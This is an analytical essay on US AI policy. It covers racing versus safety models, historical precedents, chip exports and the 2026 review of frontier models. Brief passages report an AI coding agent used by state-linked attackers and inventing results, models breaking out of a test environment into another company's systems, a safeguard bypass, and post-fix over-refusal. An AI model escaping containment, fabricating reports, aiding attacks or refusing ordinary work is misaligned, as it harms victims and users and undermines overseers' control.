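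If v is 2, w has to exceed 20. Outweighing one unit of lost ground takes five units of extra harm, because the example treats the lost ground as certain and the danger as a one in five chance. Officials who feel sure that a rival will gain ground but doubt the danger will tend to hold back on oversight.

### The race argument

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Senator Ted Cruz argued that year that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without European-style rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind such statements, which is that a country can give up safety rules now, win the race, and write the rules later from a position of strength.

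Abiri found the same reasoning in what companies told the White House in March 2025, when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that state AI laws could undermine national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models, partly to protect national security. Anthropic urged the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that developers might have to move abroad.

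These requests differ more than Abiri's account suggests. Anthropic's warning about moving abroad concerned electricity for data centres, not safety rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also asked to work more closely with the government on security, including on classified intelligence about threats and federal capacity to assess powerful models. The companies used the rivalry with China to ask for less oversight from the states and more involvement from security agencies.

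The best argument for racing holds even if the lead is temporary. Whoever first has a model that finds software flaws can repair their own systems before anyone else can attack them, and a few months may be enough for that. National rules bind only a country's own developers, so a rival gains from every month of delay. If AI systems speed up AI research, a small lead may also grow. A country in the lead can slow down later or offer to do so in negotiations, while a country that has fallen behind has little to offer. This argument is compatible with rules that cause no delay, such as requirements to protect models against theft, but not with rules whose delay reduces security more than the rules improve it.

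Abiri replies that leads do not last. He cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. That figure comes from users' ratings of chatbots, which are a poor measure of military value. Hacking tests are more relevant, and *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports results that British and American government testers published in July 2026. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so in about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what the models' developers could do with them rather than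 what ordinary customers could. The American lead in hacking was substantial, although Woodward and Rogoyski think it is narrowing.

Abiri also argues that good rules slow innovation very little, and cites research on environmental regulation that mostly found small effects on competitiveness. The comparison is loose, because a factory can usually keep selling its product while it installs a filter, but a test before release delays the product itself. A month of testing would use up a third of a three-month lead and very little of a two-year one. If Abiri is right that leads are short, a country could lose its lead through even brief tests, so his argument also depends on the claim that such a lead is worth little.

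His strongest argument is that deregulation weakens the country that tries it. In the near term, it leaves cyberattacks and mass disinformation unchecked. Later, models could guide small groups through making a biological weapon, and governments that had stopped testing models and screening DNA orders would have fewer ways to stop them. Eventually, states might rush to deploy systems they cannot control.

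There is already evidence that a country's rivals can use its AI models for cyberattacks instead of relying on their own. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the American company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the agent invented some results, which the attackers had to check.

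Screening DNA orders and watching for misuse hardly delay a developer, so someone who accepts the strongest argument for racing can still support both. The disagreement is over rules that postpone a release.

### When the prize is near and when it is distant

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which rules do more damage when the prize is close, but only if the risk is low. Advocates of racing assume the same effect without that condition.

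Two developers race through W rounds of work. Each round brings a small benefit b, which they share according to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize B. A safe developer pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a faster speed s, but has a probability p of a disaster that destroys all its gains. An inspector may also catch an unsafe developer in any round and cancel its benefit for that round. A conditional developer starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. Over time, developers imitate whichever strategy earns more.

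When the prize is near, the benefits from each round hardly matter. Two safe developers each expect half the prize after W rounds, or B/2W per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times faster but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so each expects (1 − p)sB/2W. Both do better by being safe if

p > 1 − 1/s

They may still choose to be unsafe, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet either kind of rival. Over one race against each, an unsafe developer can win three half-prizes and a safe developer only one. Safety therefore spreads by imitation only if

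p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The table shows the risks of disaster at which each outcome occurs.

| Speed of an unsafe developer | Both gain by cutting corners | Both would gain from safety but cut corners | Both choose safety without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Below 20% | 20% to 73% | Above 73% |
| 1.5 | Below 33% | 33% to 78% | Above 78% |
| 2 | Below 50% | 50% to 83% | Above 83% |

A safety rule helps only when risk is in the middle range. That range grows with the number of developers until no risk is high enough to make them all choose safety, because a single unsafe developer can win the race.

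When the prize is distant, the benefits from each round matter most, and safe or conditional developers usually prevail. They can even be too cautious. With Han and colleagues' example values and no inspections, the payoffs imply that developers would gain by cutting corners when the risk is below about 50 per cent, but conditional developers beat unsafe ones when it is above about 25 per cent. Han and colleagues would encourage more risk-taking between those two levels.

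The closeness of a prize is not enough to justify dropping safety rules. When a prize is close, developers may cut corners against their shared interest, so advocates of racing also have to show that the risk is low.

The thresholds are also too high for a technology that can hurt bystanders, because the model includes only the racers' gains and losses. In that model, cutting corners is the better choice at a 20 per cent risk of disaster and a speed of 1.5. In the two-period example, the same risk justifies an early rule if the public harm is large enough.

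Regulation in the model also requires an inspector with power over every racer. The US government has that power over American companies but not over Chinese ones. The nearest equivalent between states is an agreement that each side can verify.

### How easily inspectors can tell military from civilian use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why states can agree to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. Almost every technology has some military use, so agreement depends instead on how easily inspectors can distinguish military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to detect cheating. If the technology is deeply integrated, close inspection exposes unrelated military and commercial secrets. Agreement is hardest when both problems occur together.

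The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but a country has few enrichment plants, and inspectors inside one learn little about the rest of the economy. Frontier models also have both civilian and military uses, since the same model can summarise contracts or search a power company's software for flaws. But inspecting them could also expose customers' confidential data, which fills the data centres where they run.

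Controlling AI chips avoids part of this difficulty because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. He proposes that states allow chip exports only to countries whose frontier developers accept inspection. He acknowledges that the plan would become much less attractive if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing power.

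Vaynman and Volpe's theory is about agreements between states, but the same two features affect control within a country. A government can monitor a few specialised plants without disturbing other businesses, but not a technology that every business uses.

### Powers that security agencies already have

Most AI rules need a vote in a legislature, but security agencies can often act under existing law. In the United States, the Commerce Department can restrict exports under a 2018 law, usually without the public consultation that other agencies must hold before making a rule. Government laboratories can use classified knowledge of weapons to test models if developers cooperate. Like the standing agency that Callander proposes, these powers reduce q, the probability that the industry blocks a rule.

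Export law also lets governments act early on security risks. The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It used export law again in June 2026, against two released models, when Congress had still not passed a general AI law.

This speed comes partly from secrecy. A laboratory that discovers how a model could help build a weapon cannot publish the details, so outsiders cannot judge whether the test was sound or the response reasonable. Export licences are normally confidential too, so the public and competing companies rarely learn who received permission to buy what.

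Officials also have wide discretion, because the 2018 law exempts most export decisions from the usual procedures and limits challenges in court. Woodward and Rogoyski stress the effect on allies, whose businesses and government users lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 without warning or any remedy under their contracts. They advise smaller countries to keep open-weight models as a hedge, and Chinese companies now lead in those models. A control meant to protect American security could therefore push allies towards Chinese technology.

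Security agencies look mainly for weapons and hacking risks, so they would not normally examine a hiring system for discrimination or a chatbot for its effects on children. They can miss security problems as well. Export law governs who may receive a model but not how its developer contains it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators neglect such failures by focusing on the terms of public release.

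### Nuclear technology

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, a year after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan and eleven years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened. The act gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, a monopoly over the material for bombs and the plants that made it. The act also made information about nuclear weapons secret by default and cut off even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

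The wartime government had developed the technology and no civilian industry existed, so no company lost a market to government control. Military value also favoured control, since the state owned the programme and wanted to keep its methods from rivals. Secrecy protected the American lead, whereas a safety rule for AI might slow private developers and reduce that lead.

The US government held back on oversight of nuclear power when it wanted to build a civilian industry. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence, partly because it feared falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain in civilian nuclear power. Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote the industry and to regulate its safety. Two years later, the commission's safety advisers said they lacked the evidence to be sure that an experimental reactor planned near Detroit would be safe.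 The commission withheld their report from the public and approved construction. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, though nobody was hurt. Congress had meanwhile capped the industry's liability for accidents, and it did not separate promotion from regulation until 1974.

The commission paid still less attention to uranium miners. For years it was the only buyer of American uranium, and doctors knew that radioactive gas in poorly ventilated mines could cause lung cancer. But although nuclear technology was more strictly controlled than any other American technology, the commission maintained that its legal authority began only once the ore had left the ground. Many miners, a large number of them Navajo, died of lung cancer, and the federal government set no enforceable limit on miners' exposure until 1967.

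### Encryption

Encryption turns a message into code that only someone with the right key can read. Governments have long used it for military secrets, and the United States classed encryption software as a munition under its export rules until 1996. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but software for export usually had keys of only 40 bits.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about a trillion, and a computer can try them all. In August 1995 a French student broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in about eight days, using idle time on his institutions' computers. A 128-bit key, which Americans could use, has 2⁸⁸ times as many values, far too many to try.

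The government also looked for ways to keep access to encrypted messages. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. Adoption was voluntary, and almost nobody bought it. Encryption software was also hard to contain. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges.

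By the late 1990s, banks and online shops depended on encryption, and American software companies complained that foreign competitors were selling stronger products. In January 2000, the US government allowed companies to export most consumer encryption, regardless of strength, after a single technical review. It kept some reporting requirements and its bans on sales to certain countries.

Both of the problems Vaynman and Volpe describe had become severe by then. Encryption protects a bank transfer the same way it protects a spy's message, and it had spread throughout the online economy. The original security concern was still real, since criminals and hostile states use strong encryption too. But the harm the rule did had grown faster than the harm it could prevent, and in the two-period example that is a reason to lift it.

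The rule was meant to protect American security, but it left a flaw in American websites that was still there fifteen years after its repeal. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s, and that attackers could force them to use those keys.

### AI chips

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The US government would receive a 25 per cent share, and Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing. Under a January 2026 rule, officials would review each licence application individually instead of presuming they would refuse it, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers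 worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

The decision meets the three-part test for regulatory restraint, because the government had a control in force, loosened it and gave economic growth as a reason. The administration also argued that the chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). That was an exaggeration, since the H200 was only one generation behind Blackwell, Nvidia's series then on sale.

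The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, roughly a quarter of the 3.4 million they had requested. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as companies linked to the Chinese military, and together they account for about 31 per cent of the approved chips.

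Few of these chips seem to have reached China. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the records mark the orders as not shipped. In July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very small, and Nvidia later stopped them. The approvals are therefore good evidence of what the government was willing to allow, but not of any gain in Chinese computing power.

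Both sides of the dispute appealed to the race with China. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* that tighter control of chips was "about winning the AI Arms Race". After a classified briefing in April 2026, he and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said that export controls had strengthened America's advantage. Their joint statement, the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), gives no figures, so the public cannot check the claim.

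A former congressman makes the opposite case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, which the rules did not cover. He expects the same to happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

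The satellite case shows that security controls can outlast their usefulness, since Congress did not allow the president to loosen them until 2013. It is a weaker guide to chips, because European companies could already build good satellites in 1998, while Chinese chipmakers still lack the most advanced manufacturing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Huawei's growth is also hard to interpret, because the Chinese government was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips.

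Congress began trying to reverse course almost at once. In January 2026 Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip exports to China. The version it approved would also ban sales of Blackwell chips for two years, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the White House opposed the bill. The year before, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure from the annual defence bill.

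The balance changed in November 2026, during a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in foreign data centres. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist, as Lau and colleagues report. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the defence bill. The three were the AI Overwatch Act, a bill requiring exported chips to have location tracking or a similar safeguard, and a bill restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

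The defence bill had not yet passed, and accounts of its contents differed. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. If Eastland's account is right, the ban would not cover the H200, so the December 2025 decision would stand. The ban would mainly stop a president from allowing Blackwell sales to China, which Trump had already said he opposed.

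Security law allowed the US government to control AI chips early, but a large industry with the president's support loosened the controls within about three years. As with derivatives in 2010, the industry suffered setbacks in Congress only after a scandal had weakened it.

### Do strategic technologies always end up under state authority?

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) claims that governments have taken authority over every dual-use technology that materially changed the power of states. His examples are nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and encryption, and he expects the same to happen with AI. In its most careful form, the claim covers only national security applications.

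With that limit, the claim is largely true but has little bearing on oversight. Every government decides which technology its armed forces and spies may use. The United States, for example, runs classified networks alongside the public internet and approves the encryption that protects its own secrets, but neither practice governs how private companies make their products safe.

Without the limit, the claim fails for encryption. The government controlled exports early, then gave up most of that control once commerce depended on the technology. Grogan says that encryption spread beyond regulators' reach. Nuclear technology fits the claim far better, but it began as a state monopoly and stayed at a few sites. Chips fall in between because the government kept the power to control them, then used it to approve sales. Grogan's examples are also selective, like Dagher's list of crashes, because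 he chose technologies in which governments had taken a strong interest.

Grogan's main AI example is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use of its model Claude. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its systems, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The same military motive that leads governments to hold back on oversight led this one to use its authority against restrictions a developer had set for itself.

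Grogan also argues that open-weight models strengthen state control, because a government that holds the weights can use a model without a company's permission. But holding the weights doesn't let a government stop others who have downloaded the same model from using it.

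## How the United States came to review frontier models in 2026

The Trump administration took office in January 2025 opposed to mandatory oversight of AI. By July 2026 it had forced one frontier model off the market and negotiated over the release of another. The table lists the main steps and their legal basis.

| Date | Step | Legal basis | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety tests | Defense Production Act | Yes |
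| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order | The president's power over executive orders | Duty ends |
| 5 May 2026 | Commerce Department announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Agreements with each company | No |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump orders a review of advanced models | The president's power over federal agencies | No |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Yes |
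| 30 June 2026 | Commerce Department lifts the restriction | The same act | Restriction ends |
| July 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 widely after talks with the government | Negotiation | Disputed |
| Early August 2026 | White House completes the framework for the review | The order of 2 June | No |

### The reporting duty of 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government and share their safety test results. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, the results had to cover whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards, the same problem that led to the June 2026 directive.

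This was the kind of process rule that Casper and colleagues recommend. It gave officials information but no power to stop a release, and it did not define how serious a flaw had to be to warrant action. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the proposal when Biden left office.

Republicans and the industry saw this use of the Defense Production Act as overreach, and Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. In his own order of June 2026, he wrote that removing his predecessor's constraints had "unleashed tremendous technological growth and economic investment in AI". The removal therefore meets all three parts of the test for regulatory restraint. Some developers continued to submit models voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing centre in the Commerce Department.

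### Mythos Preview and the order of 2 June

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and government partners. The model was unusually good at hacking, and the company wanted operators of critical infrastructure to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers had similar tools. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that policymakers and security officials increasingly cited the model as evidence that AI was rapidly changing the cyber threat.

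By early May, White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for a review. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not be able to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The White House's cyber office was also working on a requirement that the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

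Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony. According to Mondaq, the White House postponed the signing over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness. The draft had proposed a review window of 90 days, and the final version allowed 30. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two versions nearly identical, so the shorter window was probably the main change. The 60-day difference matters a good deal to a developer whose lead over its rivals is a few months. The episode was a small case of a government holding back regulation to protect growth, because it narrowed a concrete proposal and the reported reason was competitiveness.

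Trump privately signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gives agencies 60 days to set up a two-part review.

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
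2. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which may be well before the public release.

The order covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground, and neither would one that might escape its developer's control. The order also gives security agencies the leading role. National Law Review notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which usually develops federal AI standards and is the parent body of CAISI, is only consulted.

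Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. National Law Review also describes the order as prohibiting mandatory licensing, but this wording is narrower than a prohibition. Section 5 preserves every power that a department already has by law. The order therefore created no licence, but the Commerce Department could still require one under export law.

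OpenAI announced within days that it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model, but it had some safeguards removed and went to fewer customers. The directive came after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The company's founder sits on Amazon's board.

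The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence the published rules would not require. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which was based on two provisions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, is meant to keep American products from foreign military intelligence services.

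The letter required a licence to give any foreign national access to the two models. Anthropic had no licence, so the requirement was in effect an immediate ban. The administration imposed it under an existing licensing power, ten days after disclaiming any new licensing power over AI models.

Two steps in the directive's legal argument were doubtful. The first was treating a foreigner's use of an AI model as an export, even though the user receives only text and never the model itself. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls this question unsettled, and the Commerce Department's earlier opinions on cloud software had suggested that such use was not an export. The second was applying the idea of a "deemed export", which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Tech Policy Press notes that applying this idea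 to AI models treats access to a capability like access to technical knowledge.

The directive's reach was the second point in doubt. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the department grounds for concern, but finds no precedent for using that rule against every foreign person. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. Once the department lifted the restriction, a court had much less reason to decide either question.

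### Why the directive closed the models to everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have excluded a Canadian working in Chicago, and it would have cut off Americans travelling abroad.

Many people also used the models without visiting Anthropic's website. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that companies had built the models into internal tools, sales platforms and agents that send requests on their own. To comply, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees and contractors.

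### What each side said

Anthropic complied but called the directive a misunderstanding. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company said officials had described only a narrow flaw, and only verbally. Anthropic had examined a report it believed had led to the decision and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, but none had found a method that worked broadly.

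Anthropic mainly objected to the standard. It argued that no developer can yet make perfect safeguards, so recalling models over a single narrow flaw would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a process set by statute and based on technical facts.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, helped defend the government's decision. In Congress, he declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that work belonged to CAISI.

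Anthropic gave the more detailed account of the flaw, but it also had the most to lose. A published government evaluation would have let outside experts judge whether the two sides disagreed about the facts or about how much risk was acceptable.

Outside reactions were mostly hostile. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who could not tell whether the government was punishing Anthropic or being extremely cautious about security. Ball found it absurd to sell advanced chips to China while barring the British from American models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the directive to drive Chinese-born researchers back to China. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic because he thought it had given the government its legal case by calling Mythos too dangerous for general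 release.

### How the restriction ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes these as government organisations, while DW describes them as a small group of American cybersecurity firms.

On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. The company also added safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older, weaker model. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

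Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but some found it worse than before, complaining that it refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding work. Anthropic conceded that some routine coding tasks would go to the older model and promised to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests more accurately. The government had thus obtained changes to a commercial product without publishing a standard that the product had failed to meet.

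The suspension was shorter than the 30-day review would have been, but it did more damage because the directive interrupted work that customers had already moved to the model. A review before release delays a product that nobody depends on yet.

Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a common way to judge how serious a bypass is. Companies could then decide which flaws to fix first and describe a risk to the government in terms both understood. A source told Axios that export controls might have been unnecessary if such a standard had existed in June.

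### GPT-5.6 and the pressure to volunteer

OpenAI was next to show the government its models, sharing GPT-5.6 before releasing it widely in July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this preview "government-mandated", but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the talks "a very productive process" and said both sides would learn how to do it better.

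Both descriptions of the preview may be fair. The administration maintained that its order was voluntary, and unlike Biden, it had not invoked the Defense Production Act. But every developer had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's product with a letter. Axios concluded that companies now had to keep the government happy. The Commerce Department had shown how quickly it could act, which gave it leverage like that of the lenient politicians in Holland's study.

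Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the result a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervened case by case while still rejecting regulation. This gives officials influence without the duties that usually come with regulation, such as consulting the public and explaining decisions. It also makes the outcome depend on a company's relations with the administration, and Anthropic's were already bad.

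### A framework that only some companies have seen

The order's 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework had been ready on time, but the official would not describe its contents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials explained the framework to invited companies.

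The order requires secrecy for the hacking tests but not for the framework. The White House nevertheless decided against publishing it, so its known contents come from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports these main points:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. It defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
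- It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the review, only some employees may use the model. The model stays in high-security storage, and detailed logs record who has access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, and no single agency is in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at this stage gives the government the most information about what customers will receive. But it leaves less time to fix problems, and it can miss dangers that arise during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

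The exclusion of open models is hard to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, so a prior review is most valuable for the models the framework leaves out. The administration may have judged American open models too weak to matter, or wanted to help them compete with Chinese ones. Inviting reviews of only the most capable open models would have been a less burdensome compromise.

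Several offices share the review. This goes against Callander's advice to give one agency clear authority, and it leaves no one clearly responsible for a mistake.

Both supporters and opponents of strict AI rules thought the secrecy was wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours enforceable rules, said a rulebook known only to technology companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Semafor also reports a worry in the industry that firms left out of the briefing might decline a review they know little about.

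In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework's text, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The largest developers helped shape the draft and knew what to prepare for, while a smaller company building its first frontier model did not. This fits the argument that rules, even voluntary ones like these, can protect established firms, though nobody has shown that the large firms asked for secrecy.

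On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, according to Watson and Rinaldi (2026), in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Reviews in the autumn

In June, Anthropic cited British tests as evidence that Fable 5 was safe. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that by September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them. The stated reason was that both companies are American. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had by then declined twice within a month to submit a model to the institute.

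A government understandably wants to be the first to learn what its own companies' models can do, particularly if they can attack its networks. But the United States could have made the change without keeping the British out altogether, since both could have tested at the same time. Two teams working independently are more likely to find a flaw than one, and the British institute was the better funded of the two.

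The federal review remained voluntary. Six companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls in September, and in December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In late November, Tam's *United States* found that Congress had several bipartisan proposals for mandatory evaluation before release, but none had become law.

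One proposal came from Anthropic. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that would let the government block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or killing or badly hurting more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

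Such a law would give companies the defined threshold and the hearing that Anthropic lacked in June. If Anthropic's account of the flaw is correct, the directive on Fable 5 would not have met that threshold. The draft would also make it harder to act on early or uncertain evidence, because officials would have to show a court that a disaster was near. A judge could reduce that problem by granting a short suspension while the government finished its tests.

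### How much testing the government can do

Kessler had told Congress that CAISI was responsible for assessing frontier models. Axios puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, about 18 per cent of the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates the centre needs for all its tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan. The shortfall for testing alone may be smaller or larger.

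The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives a lower figure of $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. By November the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

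Staffing is a difficulty as well as money. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that fewer than 1 per cent of people with doctorates in AI work in government. Testing methods also lag behind the technology. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether the booking is right, so they can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

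These figures do not measure everything the government can do. The NSA, which leads the hacking tests, has its own experts and a secret budget, so it may well be able to judge whether a model can break into a network. But outsiders cannot check its classified findings, and hacking is only one of the harms AI may cause.

In the autumn the White House asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Supporters think the change could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that hurt the industry. The June dispute shows why the critics' concern matters, because when a government keeps its evidence secret, outsiders need to be able to trust that its evaluators are independent.

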